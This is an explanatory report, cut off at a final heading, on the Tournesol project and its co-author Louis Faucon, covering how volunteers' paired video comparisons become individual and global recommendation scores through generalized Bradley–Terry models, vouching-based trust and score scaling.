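# Louis Faucon, Tournesol and the use of paired comparisons to decide what should be recommended

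## How Tournesol began, and why it asks people to compare videos

Tournesol, French for "sunflower", is a free website on which volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. Researchers connected to EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, built it, and a non-profit association supports it. A contributor picks two videos and marks on a slider which one should reach more people. Software uses these paired comparisons to compute an individual score, which reflects one contributor's view of a video, and then a global score, which combines all contributors' views. The code is open source, and anyone can download the answers contributors make public. Louis Faucon, a computer scientist who trained at EPFL, is second of the sixteen authors listed on the paper that introduced the project.

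### The argument about data

A recommendation algorithm is the software that chooses which videos, posts or accounts a platform shows each user. It learns from users' past behaviour, such as clicks, which suggest that a title and picture drew someone in, and watch time. An algorithm trained to increase these numbers will favour whatever kept similar viewers watching. Neither measure shows whether a viewer, on reflection, found the video accurate or would want other people to see it. YouTube does not publish its algorithm, so outsiders have to infer its aim. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, an early post about the project on the forum LessWrong, takes it to be the time people spend on videos. *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020) cites a January 2018 interview in which YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that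 70% of views come from recommendations.

Lê Nguyên Hoang, who co-founded Tournesol, complained in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* that algorithms built to retain viewers lean towards "sensationalist, divisive, and angering content", and that nobody outside the companies can audit them. The evidence on the first complaint is mixed. The Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People* describes an experiment that compared real YouTube users with automated accounts that followed the site's recommendations. The automated accounts consumed less partisan content on average than the users they were matched with, and the gap was wider for heavy consumers of such content. This counts against the idea that the algorithm pushes viewers towards political extremes, but it doesn't affect the founders' main argument,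 which is about where the training data comes from.

In *Tournesol*, the project's founding paper, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) wrote that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted." Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from their training data. The most influential ones train largely on material that users produce and companies gather from the web, so anyone who can produce enough of that material can steer the result. People do attempt this on a large scale. Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in a single year (6 billion according to the founding paper, 5.4 billion according to the news story it cites). Researchers, including several of Tournesol's founders, have designed learning methods that tolerate some malicious inputs, a property they call Byzantine resilience. But no algorithm can repair the damage if most of the data sources are malicious,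 and the task is harder still when the sources differ widely. Hoang and colleagues concluded that safety has to begin with the dataset. They knew of no large, secure collection of human judgments about what algorithms should promote, and inferred that no safe learning algorithm could yet exist.

That last inference is stronger than its premises allow. The possibility of poisoning is a good reason to distrust an algorithm that somebody has the means and motive to manipulate, but it does not show that every algorithm trained on open data is already unsafe. The founders also recognised that sound data is only a first condition, and their list of unsolved problems included how to use Tournesol's scores to align a recommendation algorithm. Tournesol's contributors are also strangers on the web, so whether its data counts as "controlled" depends on checking that each account belongs to one real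 person, which the platform attempted at first through email addresses from trusted institutions.

The argument does explain why the founders were unwilling to start from clicks. Fake accounts can generate clicks, and even honest clicks don't show what people think should be recommended. Tournesol addresses the first problem by checking accounts and the second by asking people directly what deserves to be recommended.

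The project also had a political side. Journalists, teachers, public health officials and lawmakers used to decide which messages a society amplified. Hoang and colleagues call such groups intermediate bodies, and argue that platforms have taken over their role without giving them any tool to exercise it online. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, platforms had to rule on health misinformation, often months before the World Health Organization did. The ambition was to build a scoring system that learns from the judgments of such people and could handle the billions of decisions a minute that no committee can review.

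### From discussions at EPFL to an association

Hoang told VentureBeat that Tournesol grew out of five years of discussions with colleagues at EPFL about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms. He also had a personal interest in the subject as a science communicator. His YouTube channel, Science4All, has more than 220,000 subscribers, according to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. He and a few friends spent a year developing the platform in their spare time, and in April 2021 they created the Tournesol Association to support it. Two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, later contributed code.

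Hoang also had a longer-term worry. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* reports that he thought it quite probable that YouTube's algorithm would reach the level of artificial general intelligence within about ten years. The post gives this less weight but sees value in the project either way, because a large set of deliberate human judgments would let researchers test methods of teaching values to machines.

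Faucon's part is easiest to trace through the papers he co-wrote. The founding paper lists the Tournesol Association as his only affiliation. He also wrote the public health article with Hoang and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, who was then at École Polytechnique in France. (The journal's header dates the article 2020, but the founding paper cites it as 2021.) With eight others, he wrote *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), which describes the six-step procedure that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023. The names after Hoang's in that paper are in alphabetical order, so Faucon's place in the list doesn't show how much of the work he did.

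Faucon's own research was about education. His profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, gives his aim as "improving the quality of information" that takes up so much human attention, and his employer as Oracle in Zurich. It shows Tournesol's code alongside FROG, a teaching tool from EPFL's CHILI laboratory. Louis Pierre Faucon defended a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory on 23 July 2021, so the two are almost certainly the same person. For that thesis, *Learning Analytics for Adaptive and Self-Improving Learning Environments for Inductive Teaching*, he developed software that adapts to individual students. In one experiment, 222 students sorted images into categories and differed in which features they relied on. The programme of Applied ML Days, under *Modeling and Prediction of User Performance and Behavior in Computer-Based Learning Environments*, lists him for two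 talks, both on classroom learning. The thesis and Tournesol both infer a hidden quantity from a person's answers, though the thesis is not about recommendation. The arguments about recommendation come from jointly signed papers and should be credited to everyone who signed them.

The health article is the most hopeful of these. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi accept that recommendation algorithms spread misinformation, but they write more about the good that the same reach could do. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which removing 10% of negative posts from the news feed slightly changed what people themselves posted within a week. They also cite a French experiment on teenagers and obesity, in which 65% of those who read a message about the social risks of obesity went on to choose a healthy snack, against 55% of those who read one about the health risks. Effects of that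 size matter when an algorithm can match messages to billions of people. They wanted health agencies and other institutions to put pressure on the companies by saying publicly that better recommendations are a health priority.

### What a contributor does

A contributor selects two videos and moves a slider between them. In the 2021 version, the slider ran from 0 (the left video was far better) to 100 (the right video was far better), and 50 meant that the two deserved similar scores. By 2024, the scale had 21 steps from −10 to 10, and its ends and midpoint meant the same as before.

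One question appears by default: which video "should be largely recommended". Hoang and colleagues considered this the bottom line for any recommendation algorithm, and feared that a longer form would put newcomers off. Those who want to say more can open nine optional criteria:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
- clear and pedagogical
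- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks
- entertaining and relaxing

The criteria are more demanding than their names suggest. A video is "reliable and not misleading" if it would improve nearly all viewers' picture of the world, despite their biases and motivated reasoning. Factual accuracy is therefore not enough. The health article gives a possible reason for this standard, which is that a true story about a child who died some months after a vaccination can mislead more effectively than a false statistic. An "important and actionable" video offers arguments with major consequences and plans that would have a large impact. "Resilience to backfiring risks" means that a video is safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers, with little danger of misunderstanding. The health article gives an example of backfiring, a randomized trial in which spots urging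 people to eat five fruits and vegetables a day had a negative effect on what teenagers ate.

Hoang and colleagues warned researchers that most contributors would probably go by a criterion's name and their own understanding of it, rather than these definitions. This affects how to interpret the correlations they found between criteria in the 2021 data. Most were weak, which they took as a sign that the choice of criteria was reasonable. But "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks" overlapped enough for them to call the three somewhat redundant, and "important and actionable" was closely correlated with "encourages better habits". The overlap may equally come from clear explanations tending to be accurate or from contributors who liked a video and moved several sliders the same way. The correlations were lower among the top 10% of videos,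 as the founders expected from Berkson's paradox. A video can enter the top group through one strength while lacking another, so selection makes the strengths appear less connected within that group than they are overall.

The separate criteria are still useful in practice. More than 50 videos in the 2021 data were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other video beat them on every criterion. The data therefore do not produce a single ranking, so the website lets users set how much each criterion counts in their recommendations.

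Contributors can skip any criterion or rate their confidence in an answer from 0 to 3, where 0 has the same effect as skipping. The default is 2, according to a reply from the project under *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*. In 2021, the scoring software used these ratings to compute each contributor's own scores and to determine how much that contributor affected the global scores. The platform also recorded response times and slider movements, which the project hoped would help distinguish considered answers from hasty ones.

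Contributors set privacy for each video, and a comparison becomes public only if they have marked both videos as public. Private comparisons still affect the global scores. The founders encouraged contributors to share their judgments publicly for the sake of research, but some are risky to publish, such as, in *Solidago*'s examples, approval of content that criticises a government, an employer or a colleague. Contributors cannot see how others voted while they are comparing videos. VentureBeat cites research on Reddit, a discussion site that ranks posts by votes, where a single extra vote in favour of a comment could lead to many more.

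Hoang and colleagues reported that by September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user and 11 appearances per video, but these averages overstate the typical case, since a few contributors had already supplied most of the data in 2021. In May 2026, the Firefox page for Tournesol's browser extension, which shows the project's recommendations inside YouTube, listed 1,707 users. This figure does not measure the number of contributors, because people can use the extension without a Tournesol account and there is also a Chrome version.

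### Comparisons against clicks and ratings

Asking for a thumbs-up or a mark out of ten would have been simpler than asking people to compare videos. The founders rejected the thumbs-up because a yes-or-no answer can't show how strongly a video should be recommended. Some videos should not be recommended at all, others are mildly worth recommending, and a few are important to show to many people.

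Hoang and colleagues considered the Likert scale, the best-known kind of graded scale, on which respondents pick one of a few ordered options. They worried that contributors might overuse the extreme values, and that different contributors might use the same value to mean different things. In their example, a mathematics video reviewed only by extremely rigorous people could get a lower reliability score than a video on another topic whose reviewers were far less demanding.

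Suppose the mathematics video deserves 9 out of 10 and a history video deserves 8. The mathematicians take two points off everything they review, so they give the mathematics video 7. The history enthusiasts take nothing off, so they give the history video 8, and it wrongly ranks higher. If one of the mathematicians compares the two videos directly, they take two points off both, which gives 7 and 6 and puts the videos in the right order. In general, a reviewer with severity *b* who sees qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂ reports *q*₁ − *b* and *q*₂ − *b*, so the difference is *q*₁ − *q*₂ whatever the value of *b*.

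This advantage has two limits. First, it depends on people comparing videos across subjects. If mathematicians only compare mathematics videos with one another, their answers don't show how mathematics videos rank against history videos. In the 2021 data, a core group of videos had been compared with one another many times, but many others were connected to the rest by only a few comparisons. With 35,000 videos there are about 612 million possible pairs, and 190,000 comparisons can cover at most about 0.03% of them, so the scores depend on long chains of indirect comparison. Second, subtraction removes a reviewer's severity but not a habit of exaggerating on the slider. The founders found two contributors who had judged similar videos in drastically different styles, one staying near the middle of the slider and the other moving towards the ends. They thought differences between these two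 people's scores would reflect style more than opinion. The slider therefore brings back part of the problem with rating scales, and the scoring method has to correct for it.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) also argues for comparisons because ratings of top content can pile up at the maximum, where they no longer show which video is better. Losing information there does the most harm, because the top 1% is what a recommender shows people. A comparison can still separate two excellent videos. Comparing may also make people think harder. In the paper's example, anyone can quickly rate a climate denialist as harmful and an expert from the UN's climate panel as reliable, but deciding which of two good climate explainers should be recommended more often takes some thought.

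The same effort is also the main drawback. A contributor has to keep two videos in mind, and on Tournesol must have watched both, whereas a rating takes one click on one video. Hoang and colleagues concede in *Solidago* that comparisons seem more demanding and so keep fewer users. They suggest that the judgments may be more thoughtful in return, and cite Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) for the claim that thoughtful judgments exclude people outside one's own group less. The cited finding supports that claim, but the idea that comparisons make judgments more thoughtful remains a conjecture. Getting fewer answers is a serious problem for Tournesol, whose co-founder told VentureBeat that its main limitation "by far, is the lack of data". Comparisons also give only relative information. They can establish that one video is better than another, but not whether either is good enough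 to recommend, which a rating shows directly.

Research on the choice leans towards comparisons. Fageot and colleagues list three empirical works in their favour, by Shah and colleagues (2016), Babski-Reeves and colleagues (2023) and Fernandes and colleagues (2023), and a theoretical one by Villemaud and colleagues (2025). The only opposing work they know of is Wang and Shah (2019). This list should be treated with some caution, since Villemaud and Hoang are co-authors of the paper that contains it. It also doesn't settle what matters most to a volunteer project, which is how much one learns from an hour of people's time when a rating is so much quicker to give. In response to that question, Fageot and colleagues propose a model that learns from ratings and comparisons together.

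## From one person's comparisons to scores, 2021 to 2026

For each contributor and each criterion, software finds the video scores that best fit the contributor's comparisons, including those that contradict one another. Tournesol's methods for doing this all derive from the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952.

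### The 2021 model and its fault

Suppose that videos A and B have hidden scores *a* and *b*, and write *t* for the gap *a* − *b*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a contributor prefers A is

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)),

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give each video an even chance. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

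The model assumes a bare choice between two videos, whereas Tournesol's contributors move a slider. The 2021 software converted the slider's position to a number *r* between −1 (the left video is far better) and 1 (the right video is far better). It then gave each answer a loss, which measures how badly a set of scores fits that answer:

ln(1 + exp(*tr*)).

The founding paper's text contradicts this formula on which video a positive *r* favours, and the later paper on the generalized model has a similar mismatch. In this report, a negative *r* always favours the first (left) video, A, which is consistent with both the slider and the formula. If *r* is −1, the loss shrinks as A's lead over B grows, so minimizing it pushes A's score up and B's down.

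If the contributor leaves the slider in the middle, *r* is 0 and the loss is ln 2 whatever the scores are. If A is four points above B and a contributor judges them equal, the answer should narrow the gap, but it has no effect on the scores. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged in the founding paper that a middle answer was equivalent to not contributing, and called for a model that could use the information in graded answers.

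### A model for graded answers

In 2023, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues provided a family of such models in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. To build one, a designer only has to choose how answers would be distributed if two videos had equal scores. For videos with unequal scores, the model multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with how strongly the answer favours the higher-scoring video, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", and both are equally likely at equal scores, the result is the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the scale of the scores.

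Tournesol uses the uniform version, in which every slider position is equally likely when the scores are equal. With *r* now running from −10 to 10, the loss for one answer is

ln(sinh *t* / *t*) + *rt*/10,

where sinh *t* is (exp(*t*) − exp(−*t*))/2. The first term is smallest when the scores are equal and grows as they move apart. The second rewards a gap in the direction of the answer. A middle answer removes the second term and leaves the first, so it pulls the two scores together, as it should have done in 2021.

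The uniform assumption is implausible, because someone who thinks two videos equally good will surely stop near the middle of the slider more often than at its ends. Fageot and colleagues list versions that favour the middle, but leave open how the choice affects the scores in general.

The software also needs a prior, an assumption about the scores before any data come in. Tournesol's prior treats scores near zero as more likely. It adds 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which pulls every score towards zero and guarantees that exactly one set of scores minimizes the loss.

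Take a contributor who has made a single comparison, between A and B. The prior pulls on both scores equally, so A ends up at *t*/2 and B at −*t*/2, and the total loss is

0.005*t*² + ln(sinh *t* / *t*) + *rt*/10.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gap when the answer favours A:

0.01*t* + (coth *t* − 1/*t*) = strength of the answer / 10,

where coth *t* is cosh *t* / sinh *t*, which quickly approaches 1 as *t* grows. The part in brackets is the average answer that the model predicts for a gap of *t*, on a scale where 1 is the end of the slider. The table gives the solutions, and shows what would happen if the prior were four times as strong.

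| Answer in favour of A, out of 10 | Gap with Tournesol's prior (0.02) | Gap with a prior of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 6.18 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

Doubling the answer from 5 to 10 makes the gap almost six times as large. The last step of the slider, from 9 to 10, adds about thirteen times as much to the gap as the first step. This is because no finite gap predicts an average answer at the end of the slider, so a full-strength answer always favors a larger gap, and only the prior limits it. The resulting gap therefore reflects Tournesol's choice of prior much more than anything the contributor knows about the videos, while the gap for a half-strength answer barely depends on the prior.

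This magnifies the differences in how people use the slider, which the founders noticed in 2021. Tournesol has to correct for these differences when it puts everyone's scores on one scale.

The software does record how uncertain a score is after a single answer. Hoang and colleagues explain in *Solidago* that it moves a video's score up and down until the loss from the comparisons, excluding the prior, has risen by one. After one half-strength answer, the gap ranges from about −0.9 to 6.2, so B could be better. After one full-strength answer, the lower end is about 3.7 and there is no upper end, so the software sets the upward uncertainty to infinity. A score with a wide range has less influence on later steps.

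Fageot and colleagues tested the family of models on simulated data. They gave 500 items random scores, generated answers from the uniform model and measured how well the model recovered the scores. More comparisons helped, as did a mild prior. When they rounded the answers to a limited number of slider positions, the error fell as the number of positions rose, then levelled off near the error for a continuous slider. Tournesol settled on 21 positions as a compromise between precision and ease of use. In the last two simulations, however, a typical item took part in about 100 comparisons, roughly five times as many as the average Tournesol user had made in total.

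Another limit of all these models is that each video gets one number. If a contributor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. When the three preferences are equally strong, Tournesol's model gives all three videos the same score, as if the contributor had left the slider in the middle each time. Such cycles need not come from carelessness, since a person may weigh importance in one comparison and reliability in the next. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in such cases, fitting the original Bradley–Terry model finds the closest preferences that a single set of scores can express, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The resulting scores summarize the contributor's answers but may misstate some of them.

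### Can a favourable answer lower a video's score?

Fageot and colleagues proved that their models are monotonic, meaning that if a contributor changes one answer in video A's favour and leaves the others unchanged, A's score rises. The theorem holds for every model in the family with the kind of prior that Tournesol uses, whichever videos the contributor has compared.

The 2021 loss, combined with today's prior, would lack this property. It would turn a full-strength preference for A into a gap of about 3.4 but a half-strength preference into a gap of about 4.6, so a contributor could help A by reporting a weaker preference.

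In a later paper, Fageot and three co-authors develop an analogy with heat that helps explain why the newer models avoid this. Scores correspond to temperatures, and an answer in favour of A acts like a pump that moves heat from B to A. The contributor's other comparisons let heat flow between videos, and the prior lets it leak away. Some of A's extra heat escapes through these routes, but A can't end up colder than it was before the pump started.

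Without monotonicity, a contributor who wanted A to do well might reasonably withhold an answer or give a false one, for fear that praising A would lower its score. The theorem removes that reason, but it does not make honesty the best strategy. In the example above, a contributor who honestly favours A at half strength raises its score from 0 to about 0.86, and could raise it to 5 by exaggerating. Fageot and colleagues present it as an advantage that alternatives gain by winning comparisons by as large a margin as possible. That is a sensible incentive for a football team, but on Tournesol the person who wants a video to win also chooses the margin.

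The theorem is also only about strengthening an existing answer. Adding a new answer that favours A can lower A's score. Suppose that a contributor's other comparisons already put A ten points above B, so that the model predicts an average answer of 9 in A's favour. If the contributor then compares the two directly and answers 5 in A's favour, A's score falls. This is reasonable, because the answer is evidence that the earlier gap was too large, but it could surprise someone who expected any vote for A to help. A new full-strength answer for A never lowers A's score.

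Fageot and colleagues also proved a limit on how far one new or altered answer can move a contributor's scores, so a slip of the mouse can do only limited damage. The limit requires both a prior and a slider with ends. With Tournesol's settings, it is about 283 points, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the scores. By the same measure, the full-strength answer in the example moves the scores by about 7, so the limit is little guide to the damage to expect.

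### Videos that nobody has compared

The generalized model gives a score of zero to any video that a contributor has not compared, even if the contributor has praised ten other videos from the same channel. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use such information without losing monotonicity.

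The obvious way to score videos can lower a video's rank when a contributor prefers it to another. This method describes each video by a list of numbers, its features, and learns a weight for each feature. A video's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Fageot and colleagues give an example with two features, in which video A is (1, 0), B is (2, 0) and C is (0, 1), and both weights start at zero. The contributor prefers A to B. B has more of the first feature, so the software makes that feature's weight negative, say −1. A's score falls to −1 and B's to −2. A now ranks above B, as it should, but it also ranks below C, which still scores 0 and which the contributor has not compared with anything.

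With two videos, the condition that prevents this is short. The answer moves the weights in the direction of A's features minus B's. A's own score therefore changes in proportion to

(A · A) − (A · B),

where the dot means multiplying matching features and adding the results. A's score cannot fall if A · B is no larger than A · A, and the same must hold for B · B so that an answer in B's favour is also safe. In the example, A · A is 1 and A · B is 2, so the condition fails.

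With more videos, answers also act through chains of other comparisons, which makes monotonicity harder to check. Fageot and colleagues give a sufficient condition, based on a matrix containing the products of every pair of videos' features. Whatever positive number is added to all the diagonal entries, the inverse of the resulting matrix must have only zero or negative entries off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry must be larger than the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row. Influence then spreads between videos as heat does, and monotonicity follows.

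Grouping videos by channel preserves monotonicity. Each video's score becomes the sum of a channel score, which it shares with the channel's other videos, and a part of its own. Praise for one video then raises the expected score of others from the channel, including those the contributor has never compared. But combining two groupings can break monotonicity even if each preserves it alone. Fageot and colleagues give an example with five items, in which one grouping joins the first three and the other joins the last three. A platform that already groups videos by channel could therefore lose monotonicity by also grouping them by topic. For any given pattern of comparisons, giving the shared features a small enough weight relative to each video's own part restores monotonicity.

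Fageot and colleagues ran their tests on artificial data. When they drew features at random, monotonicity was much less common if there were many items per feature. In an accuracy test with 25 items and 500 comparisons, over 100 runs, a model that combined individual scores with features made smaller errors than a model that used only one of them. In another test with 20 items, over 1,000 runs, adding the groups greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. In both accuracy tests, the software was given the true features or groups. Real channels are less uniform, since one channel can publish both excellent and careless videos.

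The problem also occurs when language models are trained on comparisons. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of the Llama language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and found that a training step sometimes lowered the preferred response's score. They proved that, for a broad class of methods and under mild conditions, slightly increasing the weight on a preference does not shrink the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. This is a weaker guarantee, because both scores can still fall, as A's and B's did above.

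### Comparisons and ratings together

The 2026 model, SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), uses ratings of single videos as well as comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the video and an imaginary one whose score is a threshold. A favourable rating suggests that the video is above the threshold, and an unfavourable one that it is below. The software learns the threshold from the data along with the scores. The threshold separates good videos from bad ones, which comparisons alone cannot do. If Tournesol fitted the model to each contributor separately, as it does with its current model, a severe reviewer would have a high threshold.

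SCoRa limits the effect of any single answer and has the weaker kind of monotonicity. A more favourable comparison cannot shrink the preferred video's lead, and a higher rating cannot lower a video relative to the threshold. If the model includes features, this monotonicity does not rule out the failure in the two-feature example.

Fageot and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of effort between ratings and comparisons. All their experiments used 100 artificial items. In the first, a rating and a comparison counted as equal effort, the software chose items at random, and the total ranged from 10 to 100,000 answers. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split performed almost equally well, with a slight edge for comparisons, so mixing the two brought no benefit.

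They found that mixing ratings and comparisons helped after they changed the conditions. A few items now had scores far above the rest, and the measure of accuracy gave them most of the weight. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The software also collected the ratings first and used them to choose pairs for comparison, favouring items that seemed good. Under these conditions, a mixture did best at every budget they report. The largest gain came with a budget of 100,000, when a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, ratings and comparisons were both yes-or-no answers, and the items were in five known groups. Accuracy, where 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.6 with either kind of answer alone to over 0.9 with both. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget.

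Low-effort ratings identify the promising items, and comparisons then put those items in order. Fageot and colleagues also tested a version that used comparisons in both stages, to check whether the gain came only from working in two stages. With a budget of 10,000 and each comparison counted as three ratings, starting with ratings still gave the best result, with the budget split about evenly between the two stages.

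The conditions partly fit Tournesol, where the top of the ranking matters most and a rating would be quicker to give than a comparison. But the largest gain required an unrealistic amount of data. Spending 90% of a budget of 100,000 on ratings would mean rating each item 900 times, and Fageot and colleagues concede that one user is unlikely to give even several independent ratings of the same item. Their smallest budget in the mixing experiments, 500, is closer to what a very active contributor might manage. The costs of three and eight are also assumptions, and timing contributors as they rate and compare videos would show whether either is roughly right.

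Of the models developed since 2021, only the generalized Bradley–Terry model is known to run on Tournesol, where it computes individual scores as part of Solidago. Fageot and colleagues suggest scoring YouTube videos as a use for channel groups, but they do not report deploying either the 2025 model or SCoRa on Tournesol.

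## From many people's scores to one public ranking

A global score has to combine the views of people who disagree, use the slider differently, and may have opened several accounts. In 2021, Tournesol combined everyone's scores in a single calculation that did not adjust for differences in slider use. Solidago handles these problems in separate steps.

### The joint calculation of 2021

The 2021 software chose every individual score and every global score together, by minimizing

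(loss from all comparisons) + *λ* Σ *w*|*θ* − *ρ*| + *νλ* Σ *ρ*².

Here *θ* is one contributor's score for a video, *ρ* is the video's global score, and *w* is the contributor's weight on that video. The first sum covers every contributor and video, and the second covers every video. The constants *λ* and *ν* control how much the last two terms matter, and Hoang and colleagues set both to 1.

The middle term pulls the global score towards each contributor's score. The term grows in proportion to the distance between the two scores, so the pull is equally strong at any distance. A contributor who scores a video at 1,000 has no more effect on its global score than one with the same weight who scores it just above the global score. If the term used the squared distance, a single extreme score could move the global score almost without limit. The founders called this principle "one contributor,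 one unit force".

The weight *w* was *R*/(*R* + 3), where *R* was the number of times the contributor had compared the video with others. Three comparisons gave half the maximum weight, and nine gave 75%. The last term pulled the global score towards zero. With Tournesol's settings, a contributor who had compared a video three times could move its global score by at most 0.25. This limit applied to each video separately, so someone who had compared 500 videos influenced 500 global scores.

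With many contributors, the pull towards zero hardly matters and the global score becomes the median of their scores. The 2021 data had far too few contributors for this, and Hoang and colleagues found that the scores were sensitive to the choice of *λ* and *ν*.

The founders also wanted honest answers to be each contributor's best strategy, a property called strategyproofness. Earlier research had proved a theorem of this kind for similar calculations, but Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that it did "not quite apply" to theirs. Their comparison loss did not meet one of the theorem's technical conditions, and the theorem also required each answer to concern a single score, whereas a comparison involves two. They argued that the limit on each person's influence suggested a reasonable degree of protection against tactical answers, and left it to later research to determine how much.

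### Trust from email addresses and vouching

Limiting each contributor's influence achieves little if one person can open a thousand accounts. As a first defence, Tournesol's managers maintain by hand a list of email domains on which large numbers of fake accounts seem unlikely, such as those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. Gmail addresses and personal domains do not qualify. Even if a domain's owner is honest, a hacker could use the domain to create accounts in bulk. The founders admitted that this method excluded most potential contributors and could not guarantee that there were no fake accounts. In the 2021 calculation, unverified contributors had no effect on the global scores.

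Vouching lets more people in. Any contributor can vouch that another account belongs to a human who uses no other account. Solidago converts these vouches into trust scores between 0 and 1 with an algorithm called LipschiTrust, a relative of the PageRank method for ranking web pages. Contributors with an approved email address start at 0.8, according to Tournesol's *Pipeline*, a page of the software's documentation, although the main text of the 2024 paper *Solidago* gives 1. Everyone else starts at 0. A contributor then gains, from each person who vouches for them,

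0.8 × (voucher's trust) / (number of people the voucher has vouched for + 5),

and the software caps the total at 1. It repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

The 5 represents an imaginary account that receives a share of everyone's vouching. According to Tournesol's *Trust propagation*, this keeps new vouches from taking much away from earlier ones. If a contributor with a trust score of 0.8 vouches for one newcomer, the newcomer receives about 0.107. If the contributor then vouches for a second, each newcomer receives about 0.091. Without the imaginary account, the second vouch would halve the first newcomer's trust, from 0.64 to 0.32.

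The factor of 0.8 limits what a dishonest contributor can gain. Suppose the contributor vouches for many fake accounts, which vouch for more fake accounts, and so on. Each generation has in total at most 0.8 times as much trust as the one before, so the fake accounts together have at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4. Hoang and colleagues proved that nobody can add more than 4 to the total of all trust scores by vouching, however many accounts they create.

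The theorem limits each account but not each institution, so someone who gained control of an approved domain could create any number of accounts that start at 0.8. The system's security therefore depends heavily on the list of domains.

### Voting rights, including for people without trust

If trust scores alone determined influence, a person with a Gmail address and no vouches would still count for nothing. Solidago therefore gives each contributor a separate voting right on each video they have compared, and this is always above zero. To prevent a crowd of unverified accounts from taking over, it limits the extra voting rights on a video to

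2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the people who compared it).

The software sets a minimum voting right for the video, as high as the limit allows up to 1, and raises everyone below it to that level. If two unverified people are the only ones to have compared a video, each gets a full voting right. Two hundred unverified people would get 0.01 each. If a video has been compared by 100 unverified people and ten contributors with a trust score of 0.8, the limit rises to 2.8 and each unverified person gets 0.028.

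The software then halves the voting right of anyone who has judged the video privately, and also counts them half towards the limit. Hoang and colleagues regard private comparisons as a vulnerability because nobody outside Tournesol can audit them, but the rule reduces the influence of the people the private option is meant to protect.

### Putting everyone's scores on one scale

Solidago computes each contributor's scores with the generalized Bradley–Terry model. It cannot combine these scores directly, because some people use the slider cautiously and others boldly, as the contributors "aidjango" and "le_science4all" did in the 2021 data.

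Suppose a cautious contributor's scores for three videos are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a bold contributor's are 1, 3 and 5. The bold contributor's gaps are four times as large. Multiplying the cautious scores by 4 gives 0, 2 and 4, and adding 1 makes them identical to the bold ones. Solidago makes such corrections with a modified version of a method called Mehestan. It compares each contributor's gaps with other people's on the videos they have in common, estimates a multiplier, and then estimates the number to add. It combines the estimates in a way that limits how far any one person can shift them.

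This correction cannot distinguish a cautious user from someone who really thinks the videos are almost equally good. It stretches both people's scores, so it may turn a mild opinion into a strong one.

Comparing every contributor with every other would be slow on Tournesol's server, which had four processor cores in 2023, and unreliable for people who had compared only a few videos. The software therefore starts by putting a group of up to 100 very active contributors on a common scale, then fits everyone else to it. In 2023, members of this group needed a trust score of at least 0.1. A sufficiently active newcomer could therefore qualify with one vouch from a contributor who had an approved address and had vouched for nobody else. Hoang and colleagues said they had favoured accuracy over security in this step because Tournesol had few active contributors and scaling did not seem too critical.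 However, a dishonest member of the group could affect the scale for everyone.

Even after this correction, some scores were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Solidago therefore sets the overall scale by the range that contains about 90% of the scores, so that a few extreme ones cannot determine it.

Solidago also corrects the position of zero. The prior centres each contributor's scores near zero, which is also the score of a video that nobody has judged. Without a correction, a typical video on Tournesol would score about the same as a random YouTube video, even though contributors mostly choose good videos to compare. Solidago therefore shifts all the scores so that about 15% of them fall below zero. If about 15% of scores were below −1.2, for example, every score would rise by 1.2.

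This treats an unjudged video as worse than most of the videos that people have compared. That is a sensible default, but the 15% figure is a judgment. To measure the right figure, contributors would have to compare a random sample of YouTube videos with the ones they choose themselves.

### A 20% quantile in place of a median

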